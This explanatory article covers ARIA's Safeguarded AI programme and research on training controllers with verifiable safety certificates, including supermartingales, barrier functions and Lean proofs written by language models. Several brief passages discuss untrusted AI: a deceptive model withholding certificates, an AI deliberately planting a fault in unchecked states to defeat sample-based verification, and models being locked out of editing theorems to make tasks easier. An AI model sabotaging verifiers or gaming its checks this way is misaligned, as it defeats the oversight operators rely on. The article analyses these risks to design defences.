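# Training AI to Generate Verified Controllers with Their Safety Proofs

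## What ARIA asked for, and why generating and checking are separated

A controller is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. Thermostats and autopilots contain controllers, and grid operators rely on them to match electricity supply to demand from second to second. Engineers have long known how to prove that a simple controller keeps its system stable. Machine learning can produce controllers for much more complicated systems, usually as neural networks, but a trained network comes with no proof of how it will behave. Several lines of research therefore try to get a machine to produce a controller together with a proof that it meets a formal safety requirement.

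The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, made this an explicit goal in 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (known as "davidad"), set out the reasoning in a programme thesis and split the work into technical areas. The second, TA2, covered the machine learning. ARIA cancelled TA2 in 2025 before making the main award, so the thesis is useful mainly for how it poses the problem.

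### The pieces, on an electricity grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists balancing an electricity grid as one possible demonstration. Demand changes all day, clouds pass over solar farms, and a power station can go offline without warning. When supply and demand don't match, the frequency of the current moves away from its nominal value (50 hertz in Britain), and a large enough deviation causes blackouts. The controller reads the frequency, the load on the lines and the charge in the batteries, and sets the output of generators and batteries.

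Proving anything about this controller first requires a world-model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to those settings, including what is uncertain. Some of the uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a cloud forecast. Where nobody has a defensible probability, the proof has to hold for every possible value. The specification is a formal statement of what the controlled grid must do or avoid. For example, it might require that, starting from any normal state, the probability that the frequency leaves the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz within the next hour is at most one in ten thousand. A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes that this controller meets this specification in this world-model, and it is easier to check than to find. The checker is the small trusted program that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it.

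The world-model is needed because physical safety is a property of the grid. Robustness to small input changes can be defined using only the neural network's inputs and outputs, but defining a blackout also requires a model of the grid.

Dalrymple gave the guarantees a general form. Write x(t) for the state at time t, and let θ range over a set Θ of cases, for instance every combination of season and failed power line. Then:

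For every θ in Θ, P( B(x(t₁(θ)), θ) | A(x(t₀(θ)), θ) ) lies between l(θ) and u(θ).

In words: if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a given range, and this is true in every case. For the grid, A is "the frequency is normal now", B is "the frequency has left the band", the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is one in ten thousand. (B refers to a single moment, so the modeller adds a flag to the state that switches on when the frequency first leaves the band and then stays on.)

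A specification can also compare what happens with the AI controller in place to what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Dalrymple's example sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the probability that someone is harmed in the first case but would not have been in the second, with all the unknowns resolved the same way in both. This counts only the harm the controller adds, so a controller that did nothing during a blackout it could have prevented would pass. The grid operator has to decide whether that is acceptable before any proof begins.

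### Finding an answer and checking it

The separation of generating from checking is based on the certifying algorithm, a computer science idea that Dalrymple took from Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with enough extra information for a second algorithm to confirm the answer. The second algorithm is simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand.

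Suppose a manager has a list of pairs of employees who refuse to work together and wants to know whether two shifts are enough to keep all the pairs apart. If they are, the algorithm returns a roster, and anyone can check against the list that no pair shares a shift. If not, it returns a ring with an odd number of people in which each refuses to work with the next. Neighbors in the ring would have to be on alternating shifts, which is impossible with an odd number of people. Either result can be checked without trusting the program that found it, even if that program is a million lines long and full of bugs.

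Dalrymple wanted to use advanced AI in place of that opaque program. If the checker accepts only valid certificates, an accepted certificate establishes the property regardless of what produced the certificate. An incompetent model will fail to find certificates and a deceptive one might withhold them, which would leave the operator without a new controller. But neither can get the checker to accept a controller that violates the specification in the world-model. So nobody has to settle the hard question of whether the AI is honest before using its work.

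People still have to trust the checker, the world-model and the specification. Dalrymple asked for a formally verified checker and for world-models that teams of humans audit.

The shift roster is an easy case, though, because a short certificate exists for either answer. A neural network that runs a grid may be safe and still have no proof that anyone could find or check in a reasonable time. Dalrymple therefore proposed a training loop, similar to reinforcement learning, that would turn a powerful model into a network that is easy to verify, for example by pruning it or distilling it into a smaller one, rather than searching for a proof after the network was finished. The controller and its proof have to be developed together because the controller must be designed in a way that makes a proof possible to find and check.

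### Why a proof and not more tests

People usually gain confidence in an AI system by testing it. In an evaluation, testers run the model on a finite set of inputs and release it if the share of unsafe outputs is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Dalrymple objects that both methods are informative when they find a problem, but that finding none is very little evidence of safety. Users will try inputs outside the test set. They will also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, and the number of possible programs grows even faster than the number of possible inputs. Red-teaming also takes a lot of skilled people's time.

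For the grid, a tester needs about 30,000 independent simulated hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the hourly failure rate is below one in ten thousand. That many hours is feasible, but the result is an average over the conditions the tester sampled. The average can be low even if the controller fails every time from some rare starting condition. Dalrymple's criterion requires the probability of an unsafe trajectory to be at most p per cent for every initial condition in an infinite family. A proof can establish this, whereas no finite number of trials can do so for a black box.

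The proof also has a weakness, because it covers only the conditions in the world-model, and a trial on real equipment may reveal something the modellers left out. So Dalrymple wanted monitors that compare incoming data with the model after deployment.

### The claim TA2 was meant to refute

Dalrymple matched each technical area with a sceptical claim it was meant to address. For TA1, which was to build the modelling language and the checker, the claim was that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. For TA3, the applications, it was that nobody would use the resulting systems. For TA2, it was that even if people could specify safety, training an AI that provably meets the specification would not be economically competitive.

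The planned refutation was an experiment in which TA2 would produce a learned controller for a complex and significant system, in simulation, with verifiable bounds on the probability of failure. The controller would have to beat uncertified alternatives on both ordinary performance and resilience when things go wrong. This standard is demanding because requiring a proof usually reduces performance somewhat, since the training has to avoid behaviour that nobody can verify, even if it is excellent.

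Competitiveness mattered so much because Dalrymple hoped AI developers would cooperate on a safer route, and a safe but nearly worthless method would not have persuaded them. In his simplified game, two developers each choose between mainstream development and a slower route that uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued that cooperating on the slower route becomes a rational choice if that route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than about 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

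### The four objectives

Dalrymple revised the thesis in August 2024, and the revision gives TA2 four objectives, (a) to (d).

Objective (a), world-modelling, was to fine-tune AI systems of roughly human ability to help experts write the formal model. The systems would take physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, extract equations from scientific papers, and fit the model to measurements. For a power grid, much of this work is routine upkeep, such as recording new rooftop solar panels.

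Objective (b), coherent reasoning, was to draw correct conclusions from the model once it exists. Exact calculation is often infeasible. One alternative is amortised inference, in which a neural network is trained in advance to approximate the answers to a whole class of probability questions, so that it can answer each one quickly. Another is to keep an exact search algorithm and use a neural network to choose where to search first.

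Objective (c) is to verify whether an action, plan or controller is safe enough, given a world-model and a specification. The most demanding option is to compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation and back it with a certificate. Dalrymple's candidates included barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, and supermartingale certificates, which bound the probability of failure in a random system. He wanted one proof language to cover as many kinds of certificate as possible, so that the AI could use whatever argument worked.

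Objective (d), policy training, was to produce the controllers (a "policy" is a controller in machine learning). A controller had to perform well in typical situations and carry a safety guarantee over a finite horizon (the next hour, not all future time). Dalrymple described two ways for the verifier to help during training. It can block any action it would reject, so that training wastes no effort on it. When it finds a case where the specification fails, that case can also go back into the training data, where it is more useful than another random simulation run. A backup controller, with a stronger guarantee but weaker performance, was to take over whenever verification failed.

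(c) and (d) depend on each other. The verifier can certify only what training makes certifiable, and training needs the verifier's rejections because they show what to change.

### How the revision loosened the guarantee

In the first version of the thesis, the part of TA2 that became objective (c) had one task, to search for certificates that put an upper bound on the probability of failure. The revised thesis also accepts weaker evidence. Dalrymple graded this evidence on a scale from the "Guaranteed Safe AI" framework, which he had published in May 2024 with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. The framework describes a guaranteed safe system by its world model, safety specification and verifier, and ranks verifiers by the strength of the evidence they produce. TA2 used four of the framework's levels.

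| Level | Method | What follows about the true probability of a violation in the world-model |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | Approximate but coherent reasoning over the world-model, as in objective (b) | An estimate |
| V7 | The same, plus an adversarial search for the worst values of the unknowns that have no probabilities | An estimate for the worst case that the search found |
| V8 | Amortised inference with a practical bound on its error after a finite amount of computation | An estimate with a known margin |
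| V9 | A sound upper bound, with some form of proof certificate | The probability is no higher than the bound |

V7 gives a much weaker guarantee than V9. An estimate that is correct only asymptotically approaches the right answer as the computation grows, but this alone does not limit the error when the operator stops computing. The meaning of "certificate" also changes, since at V7 it can be the recorded trace of a randomised calculation. Checking it means confirming that the trace is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, so that nobody could have picked favourable ones. This check shows that the calculation ran as described, but not that the answer is right.

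Using such estimates for training is dangerous because training keeps the candidate controllers with a low estimated risk, and some of these will score well only because the estimate is wrong about them. Dalrymple's condition that the asymptotic methods include adversarial training partly addresses this. He accepted these methods because he was unsure whether full proofs were feasible and wanted a second route open in parallel. The argument for trusting the output of an untrusted AI holds in full only at V9.

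The revision also replaced TA2's formal subareas with the four objectives and moved the work on letting affected people deliberate about acceptable risk from TA2 to TA1. Both versions planned TA2 as one large effort at a single institution, under strict security. Secrecy was needed because TA2 aimed to produce a recipe for AI that reliably satisfies arbitrary specifications, and that recipe would also work for malicious ones.

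### Funding and cancellation

ARIA opened the competition for that institution on 2 April 2025 with *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals in two phases. The first phase offered £1 million in total to as many as five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, for three and a half months of planning. The second would give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if no proposal gave it enough confidence.

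In its second-phase call, dated 25 June, ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts and required at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. Applications were due on 1 October. In that call, ARIA described the recipients of the planning money only as "a handful of teams", and it did not name them in the archived call on its *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects either.

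ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, which was consistent with measurements by the evaluation group METR. He now expected many of the capabilities that TA2 was supposed to develop to arrive soon without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. When he mentioned this to colleagues shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

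His reasoning fits some objectives better than others. General-purpose models that write formal models and search for proofs meet much of (a) and the proof-search part of (c), but it is less clear that they meet (d). The interview contains no evidence on whether a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one on a system like a power grid, and ARIA dropped the experiment without learning what the result would have been.

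Dalrymple later became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into the tools of TA1 and gave a second reason for the change of course, which was that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. "TA2" now refers to applications, starting with cybersecurity. Earlier work had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even aboard a helicopter, but the effort of writing the proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change that. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight projects share £22 million for this purpose, and a planned funding round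 for physical applications such as energy and transport will not go ahead.

Ammann still wants AI to do the search while the checker stays small and trusted, and she calls learned certificates a promising route for neural controllers whose safety nobody could prove by hand. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA theory project on supermartingale certificates, and Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads one on the formal certification of AI agents.

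## Training a neural controller together with its certificate

The supermartingale certificates in Giacobbe's project, like most certificates for controllers, are functions that assign a number to each state of a system. A controller may face infinitely many starting states, and in a random system each of these leads to infinitely many possible trajectories. But if the number falls from each moment to the next, an engineer can work out where the trajectories end up without simulating any of them. The engineer only has to check that a few inequalities hold at every state.

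The classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, which proves stability. This function, V, is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at each step. V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a function B that is negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or more, some available action must keep B from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. A system that starts there and takes such actions can approach B = 0 but never crosses it.

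In a random system, noise can push V up at any moment, so one can only require V to fall on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected future value is never above its present value, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games. In 2022 Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner and colleagues introduced reach-avoid supermartingales, which bound the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region. They trained neural controllers together with these supermartingales for systems that move in discrete time steps.

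### The theorem for random systems

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, extended the idea to continuous time. The version below comes from Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*. The state x follows

dx = f(x, u) dt + g(x) dw,

where f is the average motion under the control u, w is Brownian motion (continuous random noise), and g sets the size of the noise. The controller π chooses u = π(x). Suppose there is a twice continuously differentiable function V on the region of interest X, and a number β > 0, such that:

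- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere in X
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state
- V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state
- G[V](x) < 0 everywhere in X outside the interiors of the goal and the unsafe set

G[V] is the average rate at which V changes:

G[V](x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x, π(x)) ∂V/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ [g(x)g(x)ᵀ]ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Then, from every initial state, the system reaches the goal without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

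This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with at most 1, plays only games that lose on average and cannot go into debt has a chance of at most 1/β of ever holding β. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average holding would exceed the starting sum. The system also can't stay outside both the goal and the unsafe set forever, because V keeps falling on average there and can't go below zero. It therefore reaches the goal whenever it avoids the unsafe set.

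### A one-dimensional illustration

Take dx = u dt + 0.5 dw on the interval [−5, 5]. The system starts somewhere in |x| ≤ 1, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.5, and states with |x| ≥ 4 are unsafe.

Let the controller be u = −x, which always pushes towards zero, and try V(x) = x². This V is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial states and is at least 16 on the unsafe ones. Its first derivative is 2x and its second is 2, so

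G[V](x) = −x · 2x + ½ · 0.25 · 2 = 0.25 − 2x².

This is negative whenever |x| is above about 0.35, which includes every point outside the goal. All four conditions hold with β = 16, so the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/16, or 93.75 per cent.

The bound is true but very pessimistic. Starting from x = 1, the exact probability of reaching 4 before 0.5 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. For the same controller, V(x) = |x|^2.9 also meets every condition and gives a stronger guarantee of 98.2 per cent, with β ≈ 56. The guarantee depends heavily on the shape of V, which is one reason to represent V with a neural network, since neural networks can take almost any shape.

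With the controller off (u = 0), noise alone moves the system from x = 1 to 0.5 before it reaches 4 with probability 3/3.5, about 86 per cent. No certificate can prove 93.75 per cent here, because the true probability is lower. An engineer who trains a controller first and then looks for a certificate may have the same problem without knowing it, since a failed search doesn't show whether the controller or the search method caused the failure.

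The inequalities can also be used to repair the controller. If V = x² and u is not yet fixed, V changes at an average rate of 2xu + 0.25. At x = 2, lowering u by one unit lowers this rate by four, so training the controller and certificate together, with a penalty for violations, will push u down where x is positive and, by symmetry, up where x is negative. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, the condition holds once k exceeds one half.

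### Training on counterexamples

The usual method is counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop in which a learner proposes a candidate, a verifier looks for violations, and the violations guide the next candidate. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) applies this method to two noise-free systems with two state variables each, a pendulum that has to balance upright and a vehicle that has to follow a circular path. The controller is a network with 177 parameters.

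1. The controller learns to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the system. Starting both networks from random weights often fails, because a random controller may make the system unstable.
2. With the controller fixed, V trains on sampled states. Every tenth pass, a gradient search starts from random states and climbs towards those where V rises most over the next step. The violations it finds join the training data.
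3. Both networks train together on data of this kind. The loss at a state x is max(0, V(next state) − V(x) + δ), which is zero where V falls by at least the margin δ.
4. A verifier checks the whole region. If it finds violations, they stay in the training data for good, and step 3 starts again.

Only step 4 gives a proof, since a loss of zero in step 3 shows only that V falls at the sampled states. The verifier divides the region into boxes and computes the maximum of V(next state) − V(x) in each one. Each network unit is on when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and otherwise it outputs zero. A network is therefore a linear function once it is known which units are on. The verifier uses a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that could be on or off within the box, which gives a mixed-integer optimisation problem that commercial software can solve. It also replaces the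 nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds, so the computed maximum may be too high but never too low. If this maximum is negative, V falls throughout the box.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried six forms of V with five random seeds each on both systems. The verifier certified the training region within the 15-minute limit in 59 of the 60 runs, and the average total time ranged from 73 seconds to six minutes, depending on the form of V and the system. Their best design is a network whose structure guarantees that V is positive, so the verifier only has to check that V falls. On the pendulum, this network passed the verifier at the first attempt in every run and certified more than twice the area that a plain quadratic V did. On the path-following task, the quadratic V did better. After the verifier had extended the certified region beyond the training region, the quadratic V's area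 was on average 2.3 times that of the best network, in about half the time.

The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, where the decrease in V approaches zero and numerical checks become unreliable. It can therefore show that the system gets close to the resting point and stays close, but not that it converges to that point.

### From solvers to bounds

Many earlier methods used SMT solvers to verify certificates. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. Here the constraints describe a state that violates the certificate, so the certificate is valid if the solver proves that no such state exists. The popular solver dReal works to a numerical tolerance, so it sometimes returns false counterexamples, which add rounds of training. SMT solvers also become much slower as networks grow.

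Many neural network verifiers use bound propagation instead. They pass a whole region of states through the network, layer by layer, and keep upper and lower limits guaranteed to contain every output. Vertovec and colleagues extended this to the network's derivatives and compared it with dReal on identical barrier functions. On a network with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. On a larger one, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, their method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The bounds can be too loose to prove or disprove the condition being checked, in which case the verifier has to split the region and try again. One benchmark needed three million regions and 36 minutes.

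These bounds can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights, so the network can be trained on them directly. Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute worst-case bounds on V and G[V] over each cell, and use the total amount by which the bounds violate the four conditions as the loss. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold at every state in every cell, provided the code that computes the bounds is correct.

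In the one-dimensional illustration, the worst value of 0.25 − 2x² over the cell from 0.3 to 0.8 is 0.07, so the loss is positive even though V is a valid certificate. After the cell is split into pieces 0.1 wide, every piece that touches the region outside the goal has a negative bound. Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, a fine enough partition brings its loss to zero. Their algorithm splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

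They trained controllers and certificates jointly for four random systems, with a required probability of 95 per cent, and succeeded on all four. The hardest was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. Its state consists of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. Training took almost 23 hours. The 95 per cent requirement corresponds to β = 20, whereas a failure probability of one in ten thousand, as in the electricity grid example, would need β = 10,000.

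### Why the cost grows with dimension

The aircraft model has only three state variables, and the number of state variables (the dimension) limits all these methods. With m intervals along each of n dimensions, a grid has mⁿ cells. A hundred intervals give ten thousand cells in two dimensions and ten billion in five. Refinement has the same problem. Neustroev and colleagues halve an undecided cell along every dimension, which produces 2ⁿ new cells. They certified given controllers for two-dimensional systems, but a modified version of their code ran out of memory when Kong and colleagues ran it on a three-dimensional system.

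Splitting cells only where necessary helps a great deal. In five dimensions, Kong and colleagues needed about 342,000 cells, about as many as in a uniform grid with 13 intervals per side. But going from four dimensions to five still raised the running time from 71 minutes to almost 32 hours. These runs certified a simple controller given in advance, so the five-dimensional result did not involve joint training.

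Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train controllers and Lyapunov functions V whose outputs change at a limited rate as their inputs change. From this limit they derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, which make the estimates over each box more accurate and so allow larger boxes. The disturbances are limited in size but have no assigned probabilities, so V has to fall under the worst disturbance. Verification succeeded for all four random seeds on each of six systems, the largest being a robot arm with eight state variables. Checking the arm took about nine and a half hours on a graphics processor, and dReal had not finished after twelve hours on an ordinary processor.

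| Work | System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum, path following | 2 | Controller and certificate, no noise | 1 to 6 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Controller and certificate, 95% | 5 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Controller and certificate, 95% | 4 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | XV-15 aircraft | 3 | Controller and certificate, 95% | 23 hours |
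| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Certificate for a given controller, 95% | 32 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Flat model of a quadrotor | 6 | Controller and certificate, bounded disturbance | 8 minutes (verification only) |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Controller and certificate, bounded disturbance | 9.5 hours (verification only) |

Better bounds delay the problem until higher dimensions but do not remove it, as the jump from minutes in six dimensions to hours in eight shows. In the worst case, with bounds that use first derivatives, the number of boxes still grows as (1/δ)^(n/2), where δ is the precision and n the dimension.

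Kong and colleagues' second method uses random samples instead of cells. It trains the networks by any means, draws random states, and then readjusts only β and the last layer of V until the conditions hold at every sampled state. V depends linearly on its last layer, so this readjustment is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The method needs at least 2(log(1/δ) + d)/ε samples, where d is the number of weights in the last layer, ε is the largest share of states at which the conditions may still fail, and δ is now the risk that a misleading sample makes that bound wrong. The formula does not include the dimension of the state. For a ten-dimensional system with a given controller, the method used a million samples, took 94 seconds, and gave ε = 0.00013 at a risk of one in a billion.

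But the method leaves a small set of states unchecked, and the 99.9994 per cent probability of safe arrival follows only if the conditions hold there too. In the one-dimensional illustration, every trajectory from 1 to the goal passes through every point in between, so a fault in even a very thin strip would affect them all. An untrusted AI could place a fault in such a strip on purpose, so this evidence falls short of Dalrymple's level V9.

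### Certifying a large system in parts

An electricity grid with two state variables at each of fifty sites already has a hundred dimensions, far beyond any method that treats the system as a whole. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each part of the system, or agent, its own function Vᵢ. At every step they require

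Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where j runs over agent i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance that hits agent i, and the non-negative weights γᵢⱼ of each agent add up to at most 1 − ε. Let M be the largest of all the Vᵢ. No Vⱼ on the right exceeds M, so the next M is at most (1 − ε)M plus ψ times the largest disturbance. The effect of the starting state therefore dies out, and M settles at or below ψ|d|/ε, however many agents there are. The property is a form of string stability: a disturbance does not grow as it passes along the chain, the way a light tap on the brakes can turn into a traffic jam.

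Each inequality involves one agent and its neighbours, so the verifier doesn't have to consider the whole state. Agents with the same dynamics, the same controller and equivalent positions in the network can also share one certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one of them. Zhou and colleagues used a counterexample loop to train and verify controllers for 50 vehicles in 18 minutes, the same time as for 10. A small electricity grid with 50 inverters (150 state variables) took about 18 minutes, and a formation of 20 drones took about 20 minutes. Without shared certificates, training and verification exceeded the four-hour limit with 50 vehicles, and even with 6 drones or 10 inverters.

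The verified controllers also performed well. Under a large, slow disturbance, the vehicles' original controller, trained by reinforcement learning, amplified speed errors by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the verified controller, the factor stayed just below one. This is some evidence that certified controllers can perform as well as uncertified ones, though the comparison measures the same property that the training enforced.

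The running time stays constant only if many agents are alike. Fifty vehicles of a few kinds need only a few checks, but a national grid contains many different generators, lines and loads. Zhou and colleagues prove that if each Vᵢ is convex and the dynamics depend linearly on the agents' parameters, checking the corners of the parameter range is enough to cover the whole range. But a box-shaped range with p parameters has 2ᵖ corners, so the exponential growth returns if the agents differ in many ways. The limit on the weights can also rule out stable systems. If neighbours influence each other strongly, the weights may have to add up to more than one, and the method then finds no certificate.

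## Language models that write the controller and the proof

Neural certificates take a lot of computation to verify because a network is too complicated for algebra, so the verifier has to check the state space box by box. If the controller and certificate are short formulas, proving a single inequality can cover every state. Language models can now write such formulas and also the proofs, which are usually in Lean.

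### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "find a combination of these inequalities that gives the result". Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, but each tactic has to produce a fully detailed proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If a tactic or an AI makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof.

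Lean also lets users leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", or assume extra axioms. Reviewers therefore use Lean to list everything a proof depends on. An ordinary complete proof needs at most three standard axioms. The kernel can't check whether the theorem means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement.

### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

A proof checker is a good source of training rewards because it can check large numbers of proofs automatically. Google DeepMind used Lean for this purpose in AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later described in *Nature*. People had written too few Lean proofs to learn from, so a language model first translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but they were still precise statements that the system could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof searched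 for proofs and disproofs, and was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each one that Lean accepted. When a problem was too hard, the system generated many variants of it and trained on those before trying again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth, which was enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

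The field has moved far since then. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of AI agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform. It is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

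### Proving a theorem and making one true

The Fermat project started with a fixed theorem and a published proof, but an engineer who needs a controller has neither. The statement "this controller keeps this system out of the unsafe region" is false for most controllers, and a false statement can't be proved. The model has to invent a controller and a certificate for which the statement is true and the proof is short enough to find.

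Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, built a system for this task. One of the two supervisors was Alessandro Abate, who also leads the ARIA project on certifying AI agents. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model receives the equations of the system, the initial and unsafe states, and any limits on the control inputs. It proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller, both as formulas.
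2. The program works out which conditions the certificate must satisfy and tests them on a few thousand sampled states. If one fails, the model gets the offending states and tries again.
3. Each remaining condition goes to SMT solvers or to Lean. If a solver finds a state that violates the condition, the model receives it as a counterexample.
4. If the solvers run out of time or give an inconclusive answer, the model has to prove the condition in Lean. When a proof fails, it gets the error message, the place where the error occurred and the names of similar facts in Mathlib.

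The model can write only the body of a Lean proof. The theorem, the definitions and the controller are locked so that the model cannot make its task easier by changing them. The program also rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an extra axiom.

### A worked example

One of the test systems has two state variables and two control inputs:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

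It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed this barrier certificate and controller:

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

B is positive inside the unit circle, zero on it and negative outside. The proof has to establish four conditions:

- The inputs stay within their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) is never larger than ½ or smaller than −½.
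- B is not negative at any initial state. Its lowest value there is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
- B is negative at every unsafe state. The nearest one is about 1.83 from the origin, where B is about −2.3.
- B increases along the trajectory at every point of the circle, so nothing that starts inside can get out.

SMT solvers confirmed the first three conditions. The fourth contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers can't handle. A third solver, dReal, needs finite bounds on every variable, but this problem covers the whole plane. The last solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds, so the condition went to Lean.

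The model's first proof left out part of the name of a known fact about cosines, and the second used the right fact with the wrong syntax. Lean accepted the third. It starts from the rate at which B changes:

dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². On the circle, x₁² and x₂² add up to 1, so neither exceeds 1 and both denominators are at most 2. The first two terms therefore add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, and q lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. Hence dB/dt is at least 1 − 0.7 = 3/10.

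The true minimum is about 0.83, but any positive bound is enough. Without the controller, both inputs are zero, the first two terms disappear, and the rate at x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.71 is about −0.3. Trajectories would then leave the circle at that point, so the barrier would not prove safety.

### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of 105 systems. They took 80 from earlier work, made 11 harder variants and designed 14 new systems with five to ten state variables. Earlier collections contained fewer genuinely high-dimensional problems than they appeared to. They kept only seven of the 29 candidates with five or more variables. Many of the others were near-duplicates or had extra variables that barely interacted with the rest.

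| Configuration | From earlier work (80) | Harder variants (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The 63 are the successes that the full system reached without feedback, so feedback accounts for the other 18. The quality of the feedback mattered a lot in a separate test on 26 failed Lean proofs. The model repaired only one when told just that the proof had failed, 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when given the organised feedback described above.

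The new systems show why formulas can avoid the dimension limit of box-based methods. In one of them, eight variables form a ring, and each follows dxᵢ/dt = −3xᵢ + cᵢxᵢ₊₁, where cᵢ varies with the state but always lies between −1 and 1. If V is the sum of the squares of the variables, then V changes at a rate of at most −6V + 2V = −4V, because 2cᵢxᵢxᵢ₊₁ is at most xᵢ² + xᵢ₊₁². This proves stability. The same argument works for eighty variables, where no grid of cells would be feasible. But it depends on strong damping in every variable, and a system without such structure may have no short certificate.

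Of the 24 failures, 19 ran out of time, six before the model had produced a usable candidate and 13 during the work in Lean. Three ended with invalid Lean output, one reached the limit on calls to the model, and one ended when the model gave up. Each system had a 40-minute limit, so a failure doesn't show that no certificate exists, and more time might have solved some of them.

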